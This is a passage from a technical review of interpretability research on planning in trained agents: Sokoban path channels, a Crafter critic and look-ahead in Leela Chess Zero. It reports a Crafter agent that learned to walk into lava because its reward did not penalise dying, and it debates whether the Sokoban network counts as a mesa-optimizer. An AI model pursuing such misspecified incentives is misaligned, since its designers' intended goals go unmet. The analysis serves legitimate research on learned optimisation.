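If the path channels hold the plan from one move to the next, the network should depend on their memory more than on that of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium levels by replacing what a group of channels carried over from earlier moves with values the network computes in a single step. The channels still work, but they lose everything they had built up over several moves.

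| Channels without memory | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection controls for the number of channels, since removing the memory of 59 channels might do more damage than removing that of 37, whatever they contain. With equal numbers, the loss is still about four times as large for path channels, so most of the memory the network needs is in the path channels.

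A channel with a small drop can still be important. The 37 other channels include those for the next action and those that mark targets. The network can recompute much of their content at each move, so they may be essential even though they need little memory.

### Steering with channels instead of probes

The researchers also edited channels directly to make the agent or a box move in a different direction. They compared the success rates with those of their earlier probes:

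| Edited activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement (2024) | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement (2024) | 20.7% |

Edits to the next-action channels have near-perfect scores, which confirms that the network's choice passes through those channels, but such edits could succeed even if the network did no planning. The scores relevant to the plan are those for box and agent movement.

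For boxes, the channels' advantage over the probe is small, and the margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 for the channels, 82.5 ± 2.5 for the probe). However, one version of the 2024 paper gives a lower probe score of 77.8%. Both probe scores are best-case figures from Taufeeque and colleagues that allow three attempts, so the comparison is fair only if the channel scores do too.

The improvement is much clearer for the agent's path, from 20.7% to 53.2%. The second figure may be an underestimate, because the researchers again included positions where the agent was pushing a box. This improvement is their main evidence that the probes relied partly on correlates of the plan.

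### Making longer plans on larger boards

The extension mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards with very long paths. The network solves the level with the dead end described above at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. On the 40 by 40 version, Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the channel activations fade as the path grows, and the plan can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

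This would be expected if each extension passes on slightly less than it receives. If a mark passed on 90% of its strength each time, for example, about 21% would be left after 15 squares and only 1.5% after 40. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, and the signal would no longer fade.

Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without further training, let the network solve the dead-end level at sizes up to 40 by 40. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan on a 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop, and the activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. Weights that are too strong presumably preserve wrong paths that the network should erase.

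This is some of the best evidence for the account, because understanding the weights led to a repair that worked. But the researchers report the repair for only two kinds of constructed level, and one result doesn't quite fit the account. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that maintain the hidden state. If the path channels alone extended plans, strengthening them should have been enough. Either the other channels help to sustain long paths, or the path channels need their stopping signals to grow in proportion.

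### Other training runs

These results could have been peculiar to one network, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) agents from different random starting points. They labelled the new channels with a program rather than by hand. The program labels a channel if its activations predict a particular kind of move almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.95 (AUC measures how well a score separates two classes). On the original network, the program correctly found three of the four channels that mark the next action on the agent's square and all four that spread it over the board. It did less well on the box- and agent-movement channels, with an F1 score of 73.7%.

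The program found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. All four new networks had both short-term and long-term channels, and on average their kernels extended paths forwards and backwards. Most also had the winner-takes-all pattern. The basic mechanism therefore doesn't depend on a single training run, although the researchers mainly checked the new networks' weights and didn't repeat all the interventions.

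They also followed the winner-takes-all pattern through the original network's training. Let $s$ be the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and $c$ the average weight to the channels for other directions. Their measure is

$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|},$$

which rose sharply from −1 to 1 between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The jump looks more dramatic than it is. Whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, the measure is exactly 1, however small the two weights are. It therefore records when the signs became right, and not when the inhibition became strong enough to matter. The weights continued to grow long afterwards, to about 0.5 for $s$ and 0.2 in size for $c$. Still, the timing fits the behavioural results, in which thinking steps already helped a great deal by 70 million steps.

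### What remains unexplained

The biggest gap in this explanation is the order in which the agent moves the boxes. The mechanism above finds a path for each box, but a level can become unsolvable if the agent follows good paths in the wrong order. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch. This gap also affects the explanation of why thinking time helps, because in some levels the extra steps helped by changing which box the agent moved first.

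The agent's own path is less well understood than the boxes' paths. The channels for this path fit their labels less closely, and editing them works only about half the time. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering the shape of an obstacle can also make the network choose a different route, even when the change doesn't affect which route is best.

The researchers describe the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful. The memory experiment partly supports this, since these channels are among the 37 whose memory matters little, but the experiment didn't remove what they compute within a single move. The 29 combined channels are a larger uncertainty, because they make up almost half of the path channels and their labels are often tentative descriptions of several directions at once.

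None of these experiments measures how well the described algorithm would play on its own. Removing a mechanism can show that the network needs it, but not that the known mechanisms are enough. A direct test would be to build a network with only the labelled channels and the idealized kernels, and count how many of the medium levels it solves. If it came close to the original's 76.6%, the remaining weights would be mostly irrelevant. If it solved only the easy levels, much of what makes the network good at Sokoban would still be unknown.

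## Whether the Sokoban network compares plans: prediction, value and search

Researchers who have looked inside the Sokoban networks agree that they hold plans and act on them, but disagree about how to describe the process that produces the plans. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that their network does not search. In 2025, they called the algorithm "planning-like" but also claimed to have found a mesa-optimizer.

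Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, so they don't come from rival camps. The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. It may also partly reflect a real difference between two networks, because the groups trained them separately and on different kinds of input.

An appendix to the 2025 paper lists what a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. The path channels represent states to some extent, and the network's tendency to extend paths straight ahead before trying turns can serve as the heuristic. It is harder to establish that the network has a transition model and a value function.

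### Plans that change before the agent acts on them

Bush and colleagues decoded the planned box movements, shown as arrows, at each tick in handmade levels and collected examples of how they change. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. This route is short but would make the level unsolvable, because the box would block the corridor and the agent could no longer reach the box's left side or another box beyond it. Over the following ticks, the arrows shift to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, arrows from two boxes lead to the same target for the first three ticks. One of these boxes can't reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows from the other box lead elsewhere.

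Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The revisions do show that it drops plans that wouldn't work, but Bush and colleagues give five handpicked examples of each pattern and don't report how often the network makes or misses such corrections. The 2024 team found a level in which their own agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, so the correction is unreliable in at least that network.

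Longer corridors required more thinking steps, and the decoded plans show that the agent's planned path grows backward from the box at the far end during those steps. Once the path reaches the entrance, the planned first push changes, and the agent moves the nearby box out of the way instead of sealing the corridor. In these examples, at least, the information that travels along the corridor takes the form of a route.

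Bush and colleagues tested how the network responds to changes by adding or removing a wall after play had begun. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another in all five examples. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The winner-takes-all mechanism could also explain this, because an established route suppresses new ones. Either way, a network that compared the lengths of all available routes should have switched every time.

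Finally, they removed the agent from the board. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels it later lost them, and nobody has explained why. It also formed plans for five or six boxes after training on four. Whatever the process is, it doesn't depend on particular levels, or even on the presence of an agent that could carry out the plan.

### Two tests that found no sign of search

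A network that searches in the 2024 sense must assign values to competing plans, so Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values. They trained probes to predict the critic's output from the hidden state, and measured how much of the variation in that output the probes explained:

| What the probe reads | Variance explained, depending on layer |
|---|---|
| The whole board | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
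| One square | 41.0–79.2% |

If the network stored a separate value for each plan, the single-square probes might have given different readings along different routes. The researchers looked for such differences and found none. Since probes on averages over the board work almost as well as probes on the whole board, they think the probes are indirectly counting the squares the agent will step on. The number of remaining steps almost fully determines the value.

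This is only weak evidence that the network doesn't assign values to competing plans, because the probes were trained to predict the critic's estimate for the current state, with no labels for plans the agent rejected. The critic's output doesn't feed back into the recurrent layers, so the critic can't select the plan, and any comparison of plans must happen before the critic computes anything.

The other test used A\*, which repeatedly explores the position with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. For the estimate, the researchers added up each box's horizontal and vertical distance to its nearest target. The number of positions A\* had to explore in each level correlated weakly at best with the number of thinking steps the network needed to solve it.

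They acknowledge that the network could be searching with a different heuristic. A more basic problem is that A\* explores one position at a time, while the DRC extends many paths at once. How long a parallel search takes should depend mainly on the solution's length and much less on the number of alternatives. The earlier results on thinking steps fit this pattern, so the test is mainly evidence against a search that resembles A\*.

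The later work on the weights also removed one reason to doubt that the network compares plans. In 2024, the team had found no evidence that the network represents two plans at once, but the winner-takes-all experiment shows that it can hold two routes for the same box and select one. It is still unknown whether the network evaluates the routes.

### What the network predicts about a push

Taufeeque and colleagues found part of a transition model in the weights. It covers the box's change of position and the walls that block it, but what it leaves out matters a great deal in Sokoban. In the level below, B is a box, T is its target, p is an empty square and # is a wall.

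```
.  .  .  .
#  B  #  #
#  p  T  #
#  #  #  #
```

The agent can push the box down onto p from above. It can't then push the box right, because it would have to stand to the left of p, where there is a wall. A process that tracked only the box's position would mark "down" on the box's square and "right" on p, and would treat the target as reached.

Several of the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded start with this kind of mistake. They take a box through a corridor even though the agent couldn't reach the side it would have to push from, and the arrows then change to a route that works. Their network must therefore take the agent's access into account somehow. It might predict where the agent would have to stand, or it might use a local rule that suppresses a push to the right wherever there is a wall on the left. Either would correct the plan in this level. Levels where the square behind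 the box is open but cut off from the agent could distinguish the two, because the local rule would miss the problem there.

The path channels also leave out most of the timing. A complete transition model would return the whole board after a push, including the new positions of the box and the agent. The path marks show which squares a box will cross, but not where the other boxes will be by then. Long-term and short-term channels separate distant pushes from near ones, but this distinction is much coarser than a sequence of future boards.

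### Path activations as action values

An *action value*, or Q-value, is the return an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right].$$

An agent with accurate action values can choose the action with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activations resemble such values. Each activation belongs to a square and a direction, much as a Q-value belongs to a state and an action. Activation spreads along paths from targets and obstacles, much as information about reward would, and the direction with the strongest activation on a square is usually selected.

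But the activations don't seem to include the cost of taking steps. Suppose that one box remains and the agent can push it to its target in either 7 or 13 steps, with no extra walking. With the training reward of −0.1 per step, 11 points for placing the last box and completing the level, and a discount factor of 0.97, the returns are

$$0.97^{6}\cdot 11 - 0.1\sum_{k=0}^{6} 0.97^{k} \approx 8.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.97^{12}\cdot 11 - 0.1\sum_{k=0}^{12} 0.97^{k} \approx 6.5.$$

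Accurate action values would therefore favour the shorter route by about two points. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the network's preference for short routes to how paths grow. A path gains only a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects the box to its target first and then suppresses the other paths. The competition between paths is also biased. In the level with two equally good routes, the "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" channels, which breaks the tie.

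The claim that the activations don't capture a plan's length at all is probably too strong. Activations fade on very large boards, which would put long routes at a disadvantage, much as discounting does. This may matter little on the small boards used in training, but it means activation strength and plan length aren't completely independent.

### A race or a comparison

The network would usually choose the shorter route whether it compared route lengths or accepted the first route to connect. Distinguishing these hypotheses requires delaying the shorter route's connection.

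If a box can reach its target by a short route with 6 squares to fill in or a long route with 10, and both routes grow by one square per tick from each end, the short one connects after 3 ticks and the long one after 5. A researcher could then delay the short route by some number of ticks. If the network runs a race, it will take whichever route connects first, but if it compares scores, it will wait until, say, tick 8 and take the shortest route connected by then.

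| Delay of the short route | Short route connects | Long route connects | Race | Comparison at tick 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ticks | Tick 3 | Tick 5 | Short | Short |
| 2 ticks | Tick 5 | Tick 5 | Tie | Short |
| 4 ticks | Tick 7 | Tick 5 | Long | Short |
| 6 ticks | Tick 9 | Tick 5 | Long | Long |

Only the middle two rows help distinguish the two hypotheses. With no delay, both hypotheses predict the short route, and with a delay of 6 ticks, the comparison happens too early to include the short route.

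Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar by giving the longer route a head start. In a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right, they wrote both paths into the network's starting hidden state, each with two squares left before the target. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation, and the network chose it and erased the shorter one. When they changed the starting state so that the longer path had three squares left and the shorter still had two, the network chose the shorter path.

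The first result is good evidence against a comparison of lengths, because a network that compared 7 with 13 should have chosen 7. This result corresponds to the tie in the table, which the network resolved by strength. The second result shows that the network isn't simply biased toward the left-hand route in this level, but it doesn't distinguish a race from a comparison, since both predict the shorter route. A third trial, in which the longer path is one square *ahead*, would show whether connecting first is enough for the network to choose the longer path.

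The experiment covers only one level. It also writes in a nearly finished path, which would skip part of the network's usual process if the network collects information about a route's length as the path grows. Delaying the short path while the network builds both paths itself would avoid this problem.

Even if the network simply picks the first route to reach the goal, it may still be searching. Breadth-first search explores every position one step from the start, then every position two steps away, and so on. The first route to reach the goal is always one of the shortest, so the algorithm can stop there without comparing lengths. Almost all computer scientists would call this search, although it fits the 2024 definition poorly because it never assigns values to competing plans.

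For the route of a single box, then, "bidirectional search" is a reasonable description of what the DRC does, as long as it doesn't imply that the network scores finished plans. It is a sloppier search than the textbook version, since the strength of a path can override its length. Whole solutions are another matter. Solving a level usually requires moving several boxes in a workable order, and none of these experiments shows the network holding two different orders and choosing between them. (Researchers have asked a related question about a chess network, which might consider several lines of play.)

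### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that the network plans internally, guides its planning with a learned value function, and acts on the result. Acting on the result distinguishes it from an earlier candidate. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers are mesa-optimizers because they can perform linear regression on the examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't consider this agentic behaviour. They add that the network's learned value function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step, though in this case the difference is harmless.

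Hubinger and colleagues' original definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. One can object that the Sokoban network has no such objective apart from the process that builds its plans. Its routes tend to be short because of the speed at which paths grow, and straight because some kernels are stronger than others. Water poured into a maze also reaches the exit by the shortest route first, without having an objective. Nobody has found a component in the network that can score an arbitrary plan.

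The best reply is that this objection would also exclude breadth-first search, which doesn't score plans either. It only tests whether a position is the goal, and the order of exploration determines which plan it finds. The network's counterpart to this test is the encoder and the target channels, which mark where the targets are so that paths can grow backward from them and stop at them. Water has no counterpart, because moving the exit would not change how it flows until it reached the exit. The targets are also represented separately from the kernels that extend paths, so a researcher could in principle test whether the goal is separable from the search by writing a false target into those channels and seeing whether the network plans a route to it.

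This reply is fairly convincing for the goal of getting a box to a target. It doesn't show that the network represents anything like the total reward, or ranks outcomes as better or worse. The network therefore pursues a goal through internal planning, but it meets the original definition only if a marked target counts as an explicit objective. The evidence also doesn't yet support the claim for the level as a whole. Nobody knows how the network decides which box to move next, so nobody can say what objective, if any, governs that decision.

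### World knowledge in a critic

The argument about value in Sokoban concerns activations that only resemble a value function. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) investigates whether an actual critic contains a model of the world. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which it collects materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method, and analysed a version saved after 10 billion steps. The agent has no memory, so the critic must base its value estimate on the current observation alone.

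Naderi and colleagues change one part of an observation, keep the rest, and measure how the critic's estimate changes. For example, an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The researchers took states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each by including or removing the diamond and the pickaxe. A critic that has learned the rule should give the highest value to the version with both. They call this an *expected ordering*, and the success rate is the share of states in which the critic's estimates follow it. The last column below shows the success rate expected if the estimates were independent random numbers.

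| Expected ordering | Cases | Success rate | Random estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe together have the highest value | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe together have the highest value | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Visible water adds most value when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
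| A visible cow adds most value when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |
| An inventory from late in the game lowers the value | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

For the last row, the researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late observation from the same episode, and required the estimate to be lower with the late inventory in both observations. Because each achievement gives reward only once, a full inventory suggests that little reward remains. The critic evidently uses the inventory to gauge how far the game has progressed.

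The success rates are high, but the diamond ordering is a less demanding test than it seems. A critic that added one bonus for a visible diamond and another for a pickaxe would also give the highest value to having both, without representing that the pickaxe is needed to collect the diamond. However, extra items generally lower this critic's estimates, so the pickaxe probably gets its value from the diamond. A more direct test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because Naderi and colleagues replaced the diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine.

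Even if the critic has learned that a diamond is valuable only with a pickaxe, this knowledge about the world needn't be a transition model. The critic could have learned that reward tends to follow when both are present, without encoding how any particular action changes the diamond, the inventory or the agent's position. Such an association is especially useful in this experiment's states, because the agent is already facing the diamond and is about to collect it. These orderings don't test the predictions needed to plan a route to a distant diamond.

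A wrong ordering can be just as hard to interpret. The critic usually gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory heuristic, which they think can distort the estimates. But an accurate critic might also give the lower value, because an agent with a pickaxe has already received the reward for making one, while an agent without one can probably still earn it. They recognised this problem in the diamond experiment and excluded states in which the agent could immediately make another iron pickaxe.

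The critic's estimates also reflect an unintended incentive to die. In 69% of episodes, the agent died by walking into lava, and the game has no penalty for dying. The critic's estimate was negative in about 72% of the states immediately before these deaths. Once most achievements are complete, the agent has little reward left to gain, and because of discounting, losing a health point now outweighs regaining it later. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, stopped walking into lava to die and collected diamonds more often.

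None of this shows that the agent plans. PPO uses the critic's estimates to adjust the policy during training, but the trained policy chooses actions without using them. The critic could therefore contain a detailed model of Crafter while the policy ran entirely on heuristics that the critic had helped to train.

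## Look-ahead in a chess network, and how it is overruled

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, and its developers built it to win games rather than for research. Jenner and colleagues found that its policy network looks ahead in some positions. Later work showed that the network often plays a different move from the one its look-ahead supports.

### A network trained to match a search

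In normal play, Leela runs Monte Carlo tree search around a network that outputs a policy and a value. The experiments below mostly use the network alone, which produces a move in a single pass. Even without search, a slightly smaller version of the network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

Leela is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. In each layer, 24 *attention heads* first move information between squares. Each head computes a 64 by 64 table of weights, its attention pattern, that determines how much each square receives from every other. A feed-forward network then processes each square separately. The network scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the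 piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Because each square has its own vector, researchers can examine what the network stores at a particular place on the board, as they can with the DRC.

Leela's policy network, unlike the DRC, was trained to match the share of visits that an earlier model's tree search gave to each move in a position. Any look-ahead in the network may therefore be a compressed imitation of a search that people programmed, so it is not evidence that reward alone leads a model-free agent to look ahead. But the training target contained only the final shares, not the lines the search had explored, so it didn't determine how the network should compute those shares.

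Earlier studies of such networks mostly looked for concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) recounts some of this history. Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes for human chess concepts on AlphaZero, the program whose design Leela follows, and Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in it. In 2023, Haoxing Du studied how the Go network Leela Zero handles ladders, which are long forced sequences of moves. More recent work has turned to sparse features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) checks such features with rule-based tests and ratings from three human players. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for forks and pins that respond most strongly on the squares involved. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that,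 in an eight-layer chess network, the attention heads that matter for knight forks lie deeper at higher skill levels. But recognising a fork doesn't require look-ahead, so detecting look-ahead needs a different kind of test.

### Choosing positions with a weaker network

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used to test for look-ahead, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. Judged by its immediate result, the first move just loses a knight. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

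They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, to find the difficult ones. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, or if Leela gave less than 50% to one of them. The weak network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was fairly forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

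Activation patching also needs a second, "corrupted" version of each position. A large change would alter activations all over the network, so the researchers wanted a small one that would affect look-ahead but not simple heuristics. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for that move. From these it chose the change that altered the weak network's whole output least.

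In the knight puzzle, the corruption is on h6, between the rook's target square and the black king on h8. A piece there blocks the checkmate, so the sacrifice no longer works, although the knight can still move to g6 and give check.

This procedure saves researchers from designing thousands of position pairs by hand, but it excludes only the heuristics that the weak network has learned. Leela has 109 million parameters, nearly 300 times as many as the weak network, and may have heuristics that the weak network couldn't represent.

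### From the third move back to the first

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position. They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the target square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among all squares other than the corrupted one and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

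The square where patching has the largest effect changes across layers. In the knight puzzle, it is h6 in the early layers, because the two inputs differ there. It is h4 in the middle layers, where the rook will land two moves later, and g6 in the late layers, where the network reads off the score of the knight move.

To find what carries the information from h4 to g6, the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in its attention pattern was the one that passes information from the third move's target square to the first's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

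Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. The attention patterns of 78 of the network's 360 heads resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. For each puzzle, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square, except to the square the piece comes from. In the knight puzzle, this leaves the rook's move to h4 intact but should hide the fact that a rook on h4 gives check. The log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

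Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move's target square. Its form copies the way an attention head compares two squares:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\bigl(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\bigr).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the activation vector on square $y$, and training fits the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is called *bilinear* because its score is linear in each of the two activation vectors. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The Sokoban studies lacked this baseline.

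Together, these results meet the definition of look-ahead, but they come from a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the target square of the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining selected puzzles, the effects are generally much weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 combined.

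The network also may not need to trace the moves in order. It could have learned that a knight check on g6, an h-pawn that must capture and a rook with access to h4 form a winning pattern. A detector for this pattern would also depend on h4. The experiment with the piece-movement heads makes a purely geometric shortcut less likely, because it interferes with the consequences of the rook's move rather than the move itself. However, it doesn't reveal the whole algorithm.

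### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to later moves. In puzzles with a five-move solution, patching the fifth move's target square usually affected the first move. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its target square had a small effect, and probes identified that square only slightly more accurately than in a random network.

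The results depend heavily on the kind of position, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 has its strongest effect in puzzles like the knight sacrifice, where the opponent captures on the first move's target square and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, in lines that don't.

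The same patterns recur later in a line. The fifth move's square is most important when the opponent has just captured on the third move's square, and least important when the fifth move captures the piece that has just moved. The corresponding rule holds for the third move. Leela therefore seems to reuse a mechanism at different depths, which would be surprising if it had memorised a separate pattern for each length of combination. But Cruz states that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

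Probes can read the target squares of the opponent's moves quite accurately, but patching these squares has no strong direct effect when they differ from the target squares of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the opponent's reply is too obvious in their puzzles to matter, or because hiding the best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

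They examined only one line per position. To test whether Leela considers several lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and was confident about how both resulting lines, A and B, would continue. Patching the target square of B's third move often made the network more likely to start line A, and patching the target square of A's third move often made it more likely to start line B. L12H12 also appears to carry information back along each line separately.

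So the network can represent two lines at once, and both affect its choice. But part of the effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all moves must sum to one. If A and B start with equal scores and patching lowers B's score by 1, A's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 73%. This rise doesn't require any earlier comparison of the two lines, so the network may compare them only when it turns scores into probabilities.

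This needn't rule out search. A program that scores each line separately and picks the highest score is searching if the scores reflect where the lines lead, but nobody has shown that Leela's do. One could test this by changing what the last move of line B wins, say a pawn instead of a rook, while keeping all the moves the same. If the network evaluates outcomes, its preference should shift towards A. Leela looks ahead along more than one line in some positions, but it is not yet known whether it searches, in the sense of selecting plans by their predicted outcomes.

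### Reading out a move after every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied what move the network would play if it stopped after an intermediate layer. Their method, the *logit lens*, feeds the activations from that layer into the output part of the network. The standard logit lens is unsuitable for Leela, which rescales its activations after every step. So they set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling, which gives the activations roughly the form that the output part normally receives.

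The resulting policies play recognisable but weak chess. In a tournament between them, the Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) was 351 for the input, 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13. The full network reached 2268. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, so the final layer adds about 600 points.

The network's preferred move changes across its layers. In the knight puzzle, the readout after layer 0 favours a losing queen check. From layer 4 to layer 8 it favours a rook move that attacks the black queen, and the knight sacrifice becomes the top move only at layer 9. The table gives the probability of the correct first move in this puzzle and in another, where Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen.

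| Readout | Knight to g6 | Queen takes on f1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| After layer 4 | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| After layer 8 | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| After layer 10 | 16.2% | 59.3% |
| After layer 12 | 53.1% | 88.3% |
| After layer 13 | 33.2% | 30.6% |
| Final output | 70.7% | 5.8% |

In the second puzzle, the final network retreats with the queen, although every move except the capture loses. Sandmann and colleagues call this a *forgotten puzzle*, meaning that the correct move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters similar to those in the original look-ahead study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

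### Is look-ahead still working in the forgotten puzzles?

A correct move read out from a middle layer needn't come from look-ahead. The capture on f1 already ranks first after layer 0, when the readout favours captures and checks in general. Fifteen readouts also give a weak policy many chances to pick the right move by luck.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found results similar to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller causal effects. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and probes identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the example above, removing the one weight in L12H12 that connects the third move to the first reduced the probability of the correct capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead still supported the right move, but too weakly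 for the network to play it.

By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could use for patching. As a stricter test, they checked whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which it was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the weight in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%.

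These figures are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead supports the correct move in a substantial minority of forgotten puzzles. In others, a bias toward checks and captures may explain why that move ranked first, so the figures don't support the claim that Leela calculates the answer in every forgotten puzzle and then discards it.

The network's value estimate is also lower in forgotten puzzles, with an average winning chance of 21.6%, against 63.0% in solved ones. Once the correct move is on the board, the estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. The network usually rates the position as winning when it receives it as input, but its final estimate one move earlier doesn't reflect the win.

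### The late shift to safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, so the feed-forward step that follows must displace it. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspect that the network has learned to prefer safe play.

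They measured such preferences with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Let $c(s)$ be the engine's score for some concept in position $s$, such as the safety of one's own king, and let $s_m$ be the position after move $m$. If the readout after layer $\ell$ gives that move the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference for the concept is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr).$$

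Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that lowers it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. Over 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opposing king, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

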